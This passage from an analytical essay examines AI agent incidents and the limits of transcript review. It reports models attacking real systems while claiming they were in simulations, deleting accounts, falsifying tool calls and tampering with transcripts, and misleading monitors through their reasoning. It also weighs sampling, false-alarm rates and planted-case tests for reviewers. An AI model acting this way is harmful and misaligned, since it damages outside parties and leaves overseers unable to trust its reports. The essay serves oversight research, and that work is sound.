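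Anthropic also found an influence that didn't appear in the written reasoning. A user message limiting the task to the named systems stopped the behaviour in 90% of reruns when it was the last thing the model had read, and in 40% when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model continues partly because it has already been continuing.

### Private answers and hidden doubts

Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often when the question was described as a private note (27% of answers) than when it wasn't (13%). It acknowledged harm slightly less often just after dangerous actions (13%) than after others (17%). Anthropic calls both effects small. The first might not mean that the model was otherwise hiding anything, since a promise of privacy can imply that the questioner expects a confession.

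The model also contradicted itself. When it admitted some chance of harm, investigators asked why it was continuing. In 56% of cases, it withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated. It stopped or scaled back in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was going ahead, it called the 5% a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to between 1% and 2%. It had received no new evidence between the two answers, so they can't both be honest reports of what it believed.

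The evidence from activations supports the same conclusion but is weak. The template lens showed raised signals for words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. The tool that translates activations into English produced descriptions such as "this is real" for 44 of the 234 actions (19%) in which the reasoning referred to a simulation. It also consistently described 103 of 2,430 reassuring answers (4%) as rationalisation.

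Anthropic treats these results as inconclusive by themselves, partly because "rationalisation" may just describe text that is openly an argument for continuing. It would help to run the same tools on sessions in which the internet really is simulated and the model writes that it is. If "this is real" turned up in 19% of those actions too, the signal would mean very little.

Other evidence gives some reason to take hidden doubts seriously. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goals, and that its activations indicated awareness that these actions were transgressive. But in the PyPI case, Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

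### Opus 4.7 and the internal research model

Opus 4.7 was looking for a user's name in a fictional company's chat application. After failing for most of the session, it found a real company with almost the same name, attacked that company's website, downloaded user data and deleted an account. In its reasoning, it openly described the site as real. When asked follow-up questions, it said 89% of the time that the company was real, and 75% of the time that it was authorised to access the system.

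The model's actions fitted its stated reasons. With an added record showing a long-established business, it acted against the site in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% without the record. A banner forbidding access cut this to 23%, and in nearly all of those reruns the model only read data. A note from the operator prohibiting access cut it to zero. The written reasoning was therefore fairly faithful, though the reasons were bad. The model seriously considered permission in only 1.5% of reruns.

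The research model's target shut down partway through the task. The model spent about 50,000 tokens working out whether the internet it could reach was real, decided that it wasn't, and broke into a neighbouring system. In its reasoning, the model interpreted 31% of the evidence from this period as a sign that the internet was real, while a fresh copy interpreted 66% of the same evidence that way. When Anthropic replayed the deliberation, the model concluded in 75% of the replays that it was in a simulation.

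| | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the reasoning said about the target | Simulated | Simulated, until it recognised a real company | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Evidence read as real, in the session and by fresh copies | 1% and 79% | 31% and 66% | Not reported |
| What stopped the attack in reruns | A flat statement that the host was live | A statement in its own reasoning that the situation was real | A note prohibiting access |

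The first two columns aren't fully comparable because the research model's figures cover only the period when it was debating the question, and Mythos 5 hardly debated it.

The research model was also much more likely to admit its bias. It did so at least partly in every answer, and fully in 60% of them. But the investigators had accused the model of the bias before asking about it, and models often agree with what a questioner suggests. The same problem affects the admissions of Opus 4.7, which always conceded that it lacked permission when asked who had granted it.

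The research model stopped after it recognised a real company's name, and the recognition did play a part. The model stopped in only 5.5% of reruns with the real name, and in none when Anthropic replaced it with a fictional one. Its reasoning may therefore have given the true cause of that decision while being a poor guide to what the model usually does. In July, Anthropic had treated the stop as a hopeful sign about newer models.

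Having no way to quit the task also seems to have mattered. When the instructions included a command for ending a broken task without penalty, the research model always used it within four turns of losing its target. An investigator who read only the model's reasoning about certificates and response times could easily have missed this.

### A separate investigation at AISI

Anthropic was assessing its own models, but the UK's AI Security Institute had a similar incident in its own tests of Mythos 5, with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project, created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it, and called the people it was targeting "personas".

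In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) compared what the model did with what it said when asked. They started from the kind of summary that replaces older parts of a long transcript, and added as many as 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Then they either let the model continue, with another program simulating the internet, or asked it direct questions.

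After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in every run, counting preparation for an attack as continuing. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this comparison frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, didn't attack. But the result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, still showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

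Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the project contained a CLAUDE.md file, which supposedly marked it as bait for AI agents. Plenty of real programmers who use AI assistants have such a file. Another argument was that the exercise had to be solvable, so the maintainer had to be part of it. This assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution. Some answers cited the 2026 date, as Mythos 5 had in the PyPI case.

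Mythos 5 gave more of these bad arguments than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. All of them favoured continuing the attack. The researchers conclude that the model was probably engaging in "motivated reasoning", meaning it reached conclusions partly because of what they would allow it to do.

The one-sidedness is weaker evidence of a motive than it looks, because the maintainer was real, and anyone arguing for a false conclusion will need bad arguments more often than someone arguing for a true one. To show a motive, the researchers would also need cases in which the target was simulated, or in which the convenient conclusion was the opposite one.

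A larger evaluation covered 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Opus 5.5 in none. The newer models' reasoning is hard to interpret. In 89% of runs, Astra correctly stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, so this evaluation doesn't show whether it would have attacked real people. Recent Claude models more often suspected that they were in an alignment test, which may partly explain their better behaviour.

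Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as evidence of misalignment even when the reasoning mentions a simulation. They point out that OpenAI found such reasoning in 0.76% of its internal traffic from actual work, so models sometimes describe real tasks as simulations.

### Omission, self-deception and lying

Written reasoning can be unfaithful for different reasons. One is omission, where the reasoning leaves out something that influenced the action, though what it does include may be true. Examples are the momentum effect in Mythos 5 and the lack of any mention of permission in Opus 4.7's reasoning.

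In self-deception, the model reasons its way to an unsupported conclusion because that conclusion lets it carry on, and then relies on it. The term needn't imply anything like a human self. A model lies when it tries to mislead the reader by writing something it internally represents as false.

Each of these should respond differently to experiments:

| Experiment | Omission | Self-deception | Lying |
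| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ask about the suspected influence | Often admits it | Tends to explain it away | Answer depends on who will read it |
| Make the opposite conclusion useful for the task | Stated conclusion stays the same | Conclusion reverses | Statement reverses, but the activations don't |
| Read the activations | They show an influence missing from the text | They mostly agree with the text | They regularly contradict the text |

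Nobody has yet reported the second experiment for these models, though it would probably be the most informative. Researchers could give Mythos 5 the same ambiguous evidence along with a task that it can complete only if its connection is real, such as collecting today's exchange rates. If the model then concluded that the internet was real, its conclusions would seem to depend on the task.

If the model still said that everything was simulated, the cause might instead be a habit from training. Anthropic considers this possible because many of its training environments are simulations, and a model may have learned to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure. Such a habit would be a bad prior rather than self-deception or lying.

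On present evidence, self-deception describes the PyPI case better than lying does. Mythos 5 admitted more in private, but even then it denied possible harm most of the time, and its activations contradicted its text in only a minority of places. The momentum effect might explain why its admissions fell so sharply after it had committed to the upload, which a fixed habit doesn't easily explain.

Anthropic found no single cause of the biased reasoning in training, but it found that rewarding the model for accepting that some tasks are impossible helps. It had trained one version of Mythos 5 on such tasks, but it released a version trained without them, which employees found more usable. It now regards leaving out those tasks as a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on more of them averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with about 4.1 for the released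 model.

### How much weight the reasoning can bear

Biased reasoning can mislead reviewers as well as the model that writes it. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitors, which reads transcripts afterwards, would have caught the incidents. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions and would probably have missed that case, because it concluded from the reasoning that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

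In the research model's case, by contrast, the monitor caught the harm only because the model had written about causing it. The actions and results alone raised no alarm. These incidents don't support a general rule for or against showing a monitor the reasoning, but they do support checking a session with and without it and looking closely when the two verdicts differ. This is compatible with OpenAI's finding that monitors usually do better with the reasoning, since a monitor can do better on average and still be misled when an agent's reasoning makes its actions seem innocent.

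People who hold the second view can reply that investigators still trust the written reasoning most. Anthropic ranks it, along with answers to follow-up questions, above reruns and activations. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't verify what a model writes about itself, but they say its reasoning was "crucial" to understanding their incident at all.

This is a fair reply, but it justifies only a limited use of the written reasoning, not believing all of it. When Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack, it showed that the danger had occurred to it, whatever it concluded afterwards. A list of its commands could not have shown this. In July, Anthropic mistakenly accepted the reassuring conclusion that followed. Courts make a similar distinction when they give more weight to statements that damage the speaker than to statements that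 help.

Statements that reflect badly on the model are also fairly common. A classifier flagged mild biased reasoning in between 1.7% and 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes, depending on the stage of training. In 42% of the flagged episodes, the model argued that the tests wouldn't check something. A reader can spot these cases because the model writes down the constraint before arguing for a way around it. The classifier can't count cases in which the model didn't write such reasoning down.

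For the programmer whose test disappeared, version B would therefore be strong evidence of a bad motive, while version A would need checking. The reviewer could remove the comment and rerun the session. A simpler check, copied from Anthropic's first experiment, is to give fresh copies of the model only the test file and ask whether the test is safe to delete. If most of the replies depend on whether anyone still uses the old export format, the comment probably wasn't enough to convince the agent either, unless something earlier in the session had already settled that question.

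## What it costs to review sessions, and how reliable the reviewers are

Rerunning the model can help a reviewer check one suspicious session. But someone has to find that session first, and a large AI company has far more sessions than people can read.

In July 2026, Anthropic used AI agents to search roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three cybersecurity incidents. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, it found another set of transcripts from evaluations with internet access. These included a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first search seems to have overlooked these transcripts altogether rather than misread them.

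Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training sessions, the logs of subagents (agents started by other agents) and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, to Claude for review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

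At ten minutes each, the 9.2 million transcripts would take people about 1.5 million hours to read, or about 770 working years of 2,000 hours. Reading all 481 million would take about 40,000 working years. Ten minutes is also far too little for the sessions that mattered most, the runs behind the four incidents, which each lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

The search found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging, but four is a small sample. A search that had only a 47% chance of catching each incident, independently of the others, would still catch all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). Anthropic also knew about these incidents when it designed the search, and all four came from evaluations built by one outside partner, so they may have been easier to find than an unfamiliar kind of incident.

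The result also depends on what counts as severe. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described more cases in which Claude did things it shouldn't have on real websites, such as submitting a sensitive form or getting around a restriction on data. Anthropic considers these cases significantly less severe, so the two reports don't conflict, but the September result didn't rule out less severe cases.

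### Random samples

A cheaper approach is to read a random sample. Suppose a fraction p of all sessions are bad, in whatever sense the reviewer cares about. The chance that a random sample of n sessions contains no bad ones is:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If a reviewer reads n sessions and finds nothing, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, because at that rate the chance of finding nothing would be about 5%. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

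Reading a random sample of sessions is worth the time for common problems. A company that wants to know whether its coding agent often deletes tests could read 300 random sessions in about 50 hours. If it found no deletions, it could be fairly confident that they happen in fewer than 1% of sessions.

Sampling works badly for rare problems. Suppose 100 sessions out of 10 million are bad, which is 1 in 100,000. A sample of 3,000 would have only a 3% chance of including one of them. If it contained none, the rule would put the rate below 1 in 1,000, which still allows for 10,000 bad sessions. To lower that limit to 1 in 100,000, people would have to read 300,000 sessions without finding a bad one, which would take 25 working years at ten minutes per session.

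The rule assumes that the reviewer recognises every bad session. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles to 6/n. The rule also assumes that the sample is drawn from all the sessions. If the fourth incident's transcripts weren't among the original 141,000, sampling those more carefully couldn't have found it.

Misconduct may also be concentrated in a few places. The four incidents involved seven runs, all from the same partner's evaluations, and a random sample from 481 million transcripts would almost certainly have missed all seven. Reviewers can improve their odds of finding misconduct by sampling more heavily where it seems likely, but they will then learn less about the other transcripts.

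Before the incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations, sometimes in real time, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). It has since extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents.

### False alarms

An AI reviewer can read every session, which solves the sampling problem but creates another. Take the same 10 million sessions with 100 bad ones, and a reviewer that catches 95% of bad sessions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones:

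| | Bad sessions | Harmless sessions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Flagged | 95 | 99,999 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,899,901 |

About one flag in 1,050 is correct. At ten minutes per flag, checking them all by hand would take more than eight working years.

If the problem were more common, with 5% of sessions bad, about 83% of the same reviewer's flags would be correct. A good score on a benchmark with many bad sessions therefore doesn't show that a reviewer can find rare misconduct.

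When misconduct is rare, reducing false alarms helps much more than catching the last few bad sessions. If 100 of about 10 million sessions are bad, a reviewer that catches 95 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless sessions raises about 100,000 false alarms. Catching the other five would add five correct flags, while wrongly flagging only 0.01% of harmless sessions would remove about 99,000 incorrect ones.

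One way to do this is to have a second reviewer check the first one's flags. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, about 90 correct flags and 1,000 false ones would remain, and a person could check them all in about a month. But two AI models would probably wrongly flag many of the same sessions, especially if they were copies of one model. They could also miss the same sessions that should be flagged. The reasoning that led Anthropic's monitor to conclude that Mythos 5 was in a simulation might well lead a second monitor to the same conclusion.

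### AI analysts at OpenAI

Wijk and colleagues had far fewer transcripts to review (1,300) when they investigated the Hugging Face attack, but most were extremely long. If the transcripts had averaged just a million tokens each, one person reading 250 words a minute would have needed more than 30 working years to read them all. They had six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

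They estimate that this used about $400,000 in model credits, which OpenAI provided free. OpenAI also raised their processing limit from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the last. The credits come to about $300 per transcript, though they also covered repeated passes and the analysis of the agents' message board. At that price, reviewing 9.2 million transcripts would cost nearly $3 billion. Ordinary transcripts are shorter and cheaper to read, but a review this thorough is realistic only for incidents that someone has already found.

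The investigators did much of the work in sweeps. For each sweep, they described a behaviour, such as trying to alert a human, and Sol went through all the transcripts and listed the relevant entries, each with an explanation and an importance score from 1 to 5. Other agents read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, then wrote reports. The investigators ran twelve sweeps in total.

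The analysts made some basic errors. One left a large amount of data out of an early figure, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. The search for agents alerting humans returned ten hits, but only three to six of them showed an agent even considering it.

The results also depended on the question asked. One sweep found that at least 20% of agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%. A general search for deception missed the falsified tool calls. The investigators found them, in at least 96 transcripts, only after adding a sweep for tampering, which still missed several cases, including the agent that had founded the message board.

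The most worrying error for judging intent is that Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project under the harmless-looking label "isolated diagnostics". The analyst's summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had a second analyst look at the case, and it suggested that the first might have made the agent sound *more* worrying than it was. It argued that other agents on the message board had approved the change and that, for all the agent knew, the project's owner might have approved it too.

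Neither analyst lied outright, but the investigators worry that Sol's choice of examples and its summaries of them may have made the agents look more honest than they were. In the test-suite case, an analyst that summarized too favorably might write "removed an obsolete test". A reviewer who saw only that summary wouldn't know that "obsolete" came from a comment nobody had checked.

Wijk and colleagues also warn that Sol might have misled them deliberately. About 5% of the agents in the attack were based on Sol, and the investigators thought that reading transcripts of agents helping one another might make an analyst more likely to help them too. They didn't notice any lies in its analysis, but they aren't confident that they would have. A model from another company would seem to have less reason to protect these agents, though it might share some of Sol's other weaknesses.

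The investigators believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors. They also say that they could not have done the investigation in the time they had without AI.

People can rely more safely on AI reviewers to find relevant entries than to draw conclusions about a whole collection, because the entries are easier to check. When the investigators tested how complete their transcripts were, an AI analyst searched for the tool calls that had posted messages, and a person could look up each one it found. But when an analyst reported that agents rarely tried to deceive humans, nobody could check the claim without going through the transcripts again.

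### Human reviewers

Human reviewers have their own weaknesses, and working with AI can make some of them worse. Sol's reports to Wijk and colleagues ran to well over a thousand pages, were often hard to understand, and didn't always highlight the most important findings. The investigators checked what they could, but excerpts were hard to interpret without a lot of context, and in practice they had to defer substantially to the analysts. For at least three of the twelve sweeps, the investigators didn't have time on their last visit to read and use much of the analysis.

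People can also overrule an AI reviewer that is right. In spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments (the tasks and simulated surroundings in which a model practises) faster than it could check them. Automated monitors flagged the suspicious ones, and a person had to decide on each. Flawed environments began to appear faster than people could fix them or filter them out. Anthropic later found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training longer than necessary.

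Anthropic doesn't explain why the reviewers dismissed these flags. Time pressure may have contributed, or their criteria may have made it too easy to dismiss a flag. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria. Reviewers can also get into the habit of dismissing flags when nearly all of them are false, but that seems less likely here because the problems weren't rare. During a freeze of about a month that began in April, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its training environments for problems and put them back only after fixing them.

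Fatigue is another likely problem. Psychologists have known since wartime studies of radar operators that people watching for rare signals miss more of them as a shift goes on. Reading transcripts is a different task, but a reviewer who has to read 1,000 harmless sessions to find one bad one is in a similar position.

The agreement of nearly 90% between human judges of web and phone tasks is probably a best case for human reviewers, because the sessions were fairly short and the judges had a written goal and a simple question about whether the agent had met it. Shen and colleagues' human annotator did little better than the AI judges on the harder question of where a coding session had gone wrong.

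### A reusable record of each session

An organisation may have to search the same transcripts again whenever it adopts a new rule. In *Write Once, Check Many*, Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026) tested a way to avoid rereading them. One model, the writer, reads each transcript once and writes a ledger, a short factual record of what the agent did. The writer isn't given the rules that will matter later, and it is instructed to leave out judgements. When a new rule arrives, a second model, the reader, checks the ledger against it without seeing the transcript. The reader gives a verdict and a suspicion score from 1 to 10.

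A good ledger for the test-suite session would record that the agent read `test_old_export.py`, found a comment describing the test as obsolete, deleted the file, ran the remaining 411 tests and reported that all tests passed. If the company later banned agents from deleting tests without approval, the reader could spot the deletion from the ledger alone.

Nagarajan and colleagues used 900 transcripts, 300 from each of three benchmarks. Two simulate customer service. In the third, SHADE-Arena, the agent had secretly completed a harmful side task in half of the sessions. Scripts checked the tool results to determine whether each session broke each rule, so the correct answers didn't depend on labels from another model.

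The main measure is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen session that broke the rule gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen one that didn't, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The best ledgers were plain chronological accounts of about 1,100 tokens. A model with 12 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) did at least as well with these ledgers as with the full transcripts on all eight sets of rules, and significantly better on four.

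On SHADE-Arena rules that combine several facts, it also beat a 31-billion-parameter model that read the full transcripts, by 0.777 to 0.713. The average hides large differences:

| Rule | Ledger, 12 billion | Full transcript, 12 billion | Full transcript, 31 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No email to an outside address the user didn't mention | 0.668 | 0.668 | 0.588 |
| No email to anyone the user didn't mention | 0.840 | 0.591 | 0.630 |
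| No address in a spreadsheet that the user didn't mention | 0.637 | 0.642 | 0.649 |
| No more than $100 in total payments | 0.965 | 0.924 | 0.986 |
| Average | 0.777 | 0.706 | 0.713 |

Most of the ledger's lead comes from the second rule, a rough test for overreach that compares the agent's actions with what the user asked for. A likely reason is that a short record puts the request close to the email addresses, while a transcript may separate them by thousands of lines. When Nagarajan and colleagues gave the reader the full action log as well as the ledger, the reader's average on these rules fell to 0.691. The model that read full transcripts largely caught up when it had to list the relevant actions before deciding, but it had to repeat that work for every rule.

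Ledgers also save tokens if an organisation checks more than one rule. Checking a single rule on a SHADE-Arena session took about 34,000 tokens with a ledger, including the tokens used to write it, and 30,000 without. Each further check took about 2,000 tokens, so eight separate checks took 45,000 to 50,000 tokens instead of 240,000. The saving mostly disappears if the organisation knows all its rules in advance and can check them together.

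These readers are still far too inaccurate to find rare misconduct. When Nagarajan and colleagues allowed at most 10% false alarms, the ledger reader caught 60% of violations of the combined rules, compared with 45% for the larger model and 6% for the same-sized one. At those rates, if 100 of 10 million sessions were bad, the ledger reader would find 60 of them and raise about a million false alarms. Both models are small, and leading models would probably do much better.

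Ledgers also lose information, which every later check then misses. Nagarajan and colleagues examined 611 actions involving a recipient, an amount or a file. Chronological ledgers kept that detail with the action in 71% of cases, compared with 30% for ledgers that followed a fixed template. One fixed-template ledger summarised ten purchases in a single line and left out the amount, which would be needed to check a spending rule.

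Ledgers did worst in three situations:

- When agents operated a computer, much of the evidence was in long files and command outputs. The ledger reader scored 0.770 and the full transcript 0.896.
- Some rules depended on what a message said, such as a ban on sharing private information. The full transcript scored 0.127 higher on these.
- In one benchmark, the user could also act through tools, and the ledgers often didn't record whether the user or the agent had done something.

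The second weakness would matter in the test-suite case if the company later required agents to tell users about deleted files. To check whether the agent had done so, the reader would need enough detail about the closing message to see that the deletion wasn't mentioned.

The ledgers are also records of actions. Nagarajan and colleagues removed hidden reasoning from the SHADE-Arena transcripts, so their results don't show whether a ledger could preserve what a reviewer needs to judge an agent's aim. They also didn't test agents that try to make the ledger's writer leave something out. They advise organisations to keep the raw transcripts and to have a person read them before any decision with serious consequences.

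### How long incidents went unnoticed

Even a reliable reviewer is of limited use if the review comes months late. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a website run by the Philadelphia police. Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model's task was to think up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded.

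A rule that flagged every form submitted to a police website could have caught this from the action log, without anyone working out the model's aim. But someone would have had to think of the rule and apply it to these sessions.

Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents also went unnoticed for a long time:

| Incident | When it happened | What happened later | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack by an early version of Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | Anthropic found it in August | At least six months |
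| The earliest of the first three incidents | April 2026 | Anthropic began its review on 23 July | At least 12 weeks |
| False tip to the police | 18 July 2026 | Anthropic told the police on 7 October | 81 days |

The last delay includes the time Anthropic took to notify the police after finding the tip, so it isn't directly comparable with the other two. The July review started because OpenAI had disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment, not because a monitor had raised an alarm. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day the review began, after finding transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet.

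OpenAI's review also took months. In late September, two months after it disclosed the Hugging Face attack, the company was still trying to establish everything its agents had done, two people briefed on the matter told Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz (2026, *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*). OpenAI had just announced that agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users, and it declined to say when the agents had posted them. It also disclosed dozens of incidents involving other organisations (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*). By early October, it had notified more than 100 organisations, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026).

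Sampling makes such delays likely. If one bad session happens each week and reviewers read a random 1% of sessions, they will read their first bad one after about 100 weeks on average. By then, the evidence may be gone. Under Anthropic's default retention period of 30 days in 2025, a customer who became suspicious after 81 days would have had to rely on their own records.

### Testing reviewers with planted cases

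A company could test how reliable its reviewers are by mixing sessions with known misconduct into the ordinary ones, without telling the reviewers which they are. If a reviewer catches all of 300 planted sessions, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the reviewer would catch more than 99% of similar sessions.

To measure false alarms, the company needs many more sessions but little extra human reading, because only a flagged session can be a false alarm. If a reviewer raises no false alarms in 300,000 ordinary sessions, its false-alarm rate is probably below 1 in 100,000, which would mean at most about 100 false alarms in 10 million sessions.

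The hard part is making the planted sessions realistic. Duan and colleagues' method found most planted errors but missed most natural ones. The company should therefore include replays of real incidents and keep adding new kinds of misconduct that weren't used to design the reviewer. It should report the catch rate for each kind separately, since a reviewer could do well overall and still miss every falsified tool call.

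Some of the tests should target the weaknesses that Wijk and colleagues found. To see whether an AI reviewer takes the agent's side, researchers could give it pairs of transcripts with identical actions but a good excuse from the agent in only one. The reviewer might reasonably judge the agent's aim differently in the two transcripts, but it should describe the actions the same way.

Researchers could also plant messages in which an agent asks the reviewer not to report it, and compare reviewers based on the same model as the agent with reviewers from another company. If the reviewers reported the agent anyway, that would be weaker evidence than if they complied, because a model that meant to mislead people might recognise the test and behave well.

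The people who rely on AI reviewers need testing too. Researchers could give some of them the raw transcript, some an AI summary, and some a summary with links to the entries behind each claim. The researchers would plant errors in a few summaries, such as a deletion described as routine cleanup, and count how many each group noticed. If people with links caught most of the errors, a company could reasonably let AI do the reading and have a person check the serious cases. If people usually accepted the false summaries, human approval of an AI reviewer's report would add very little.
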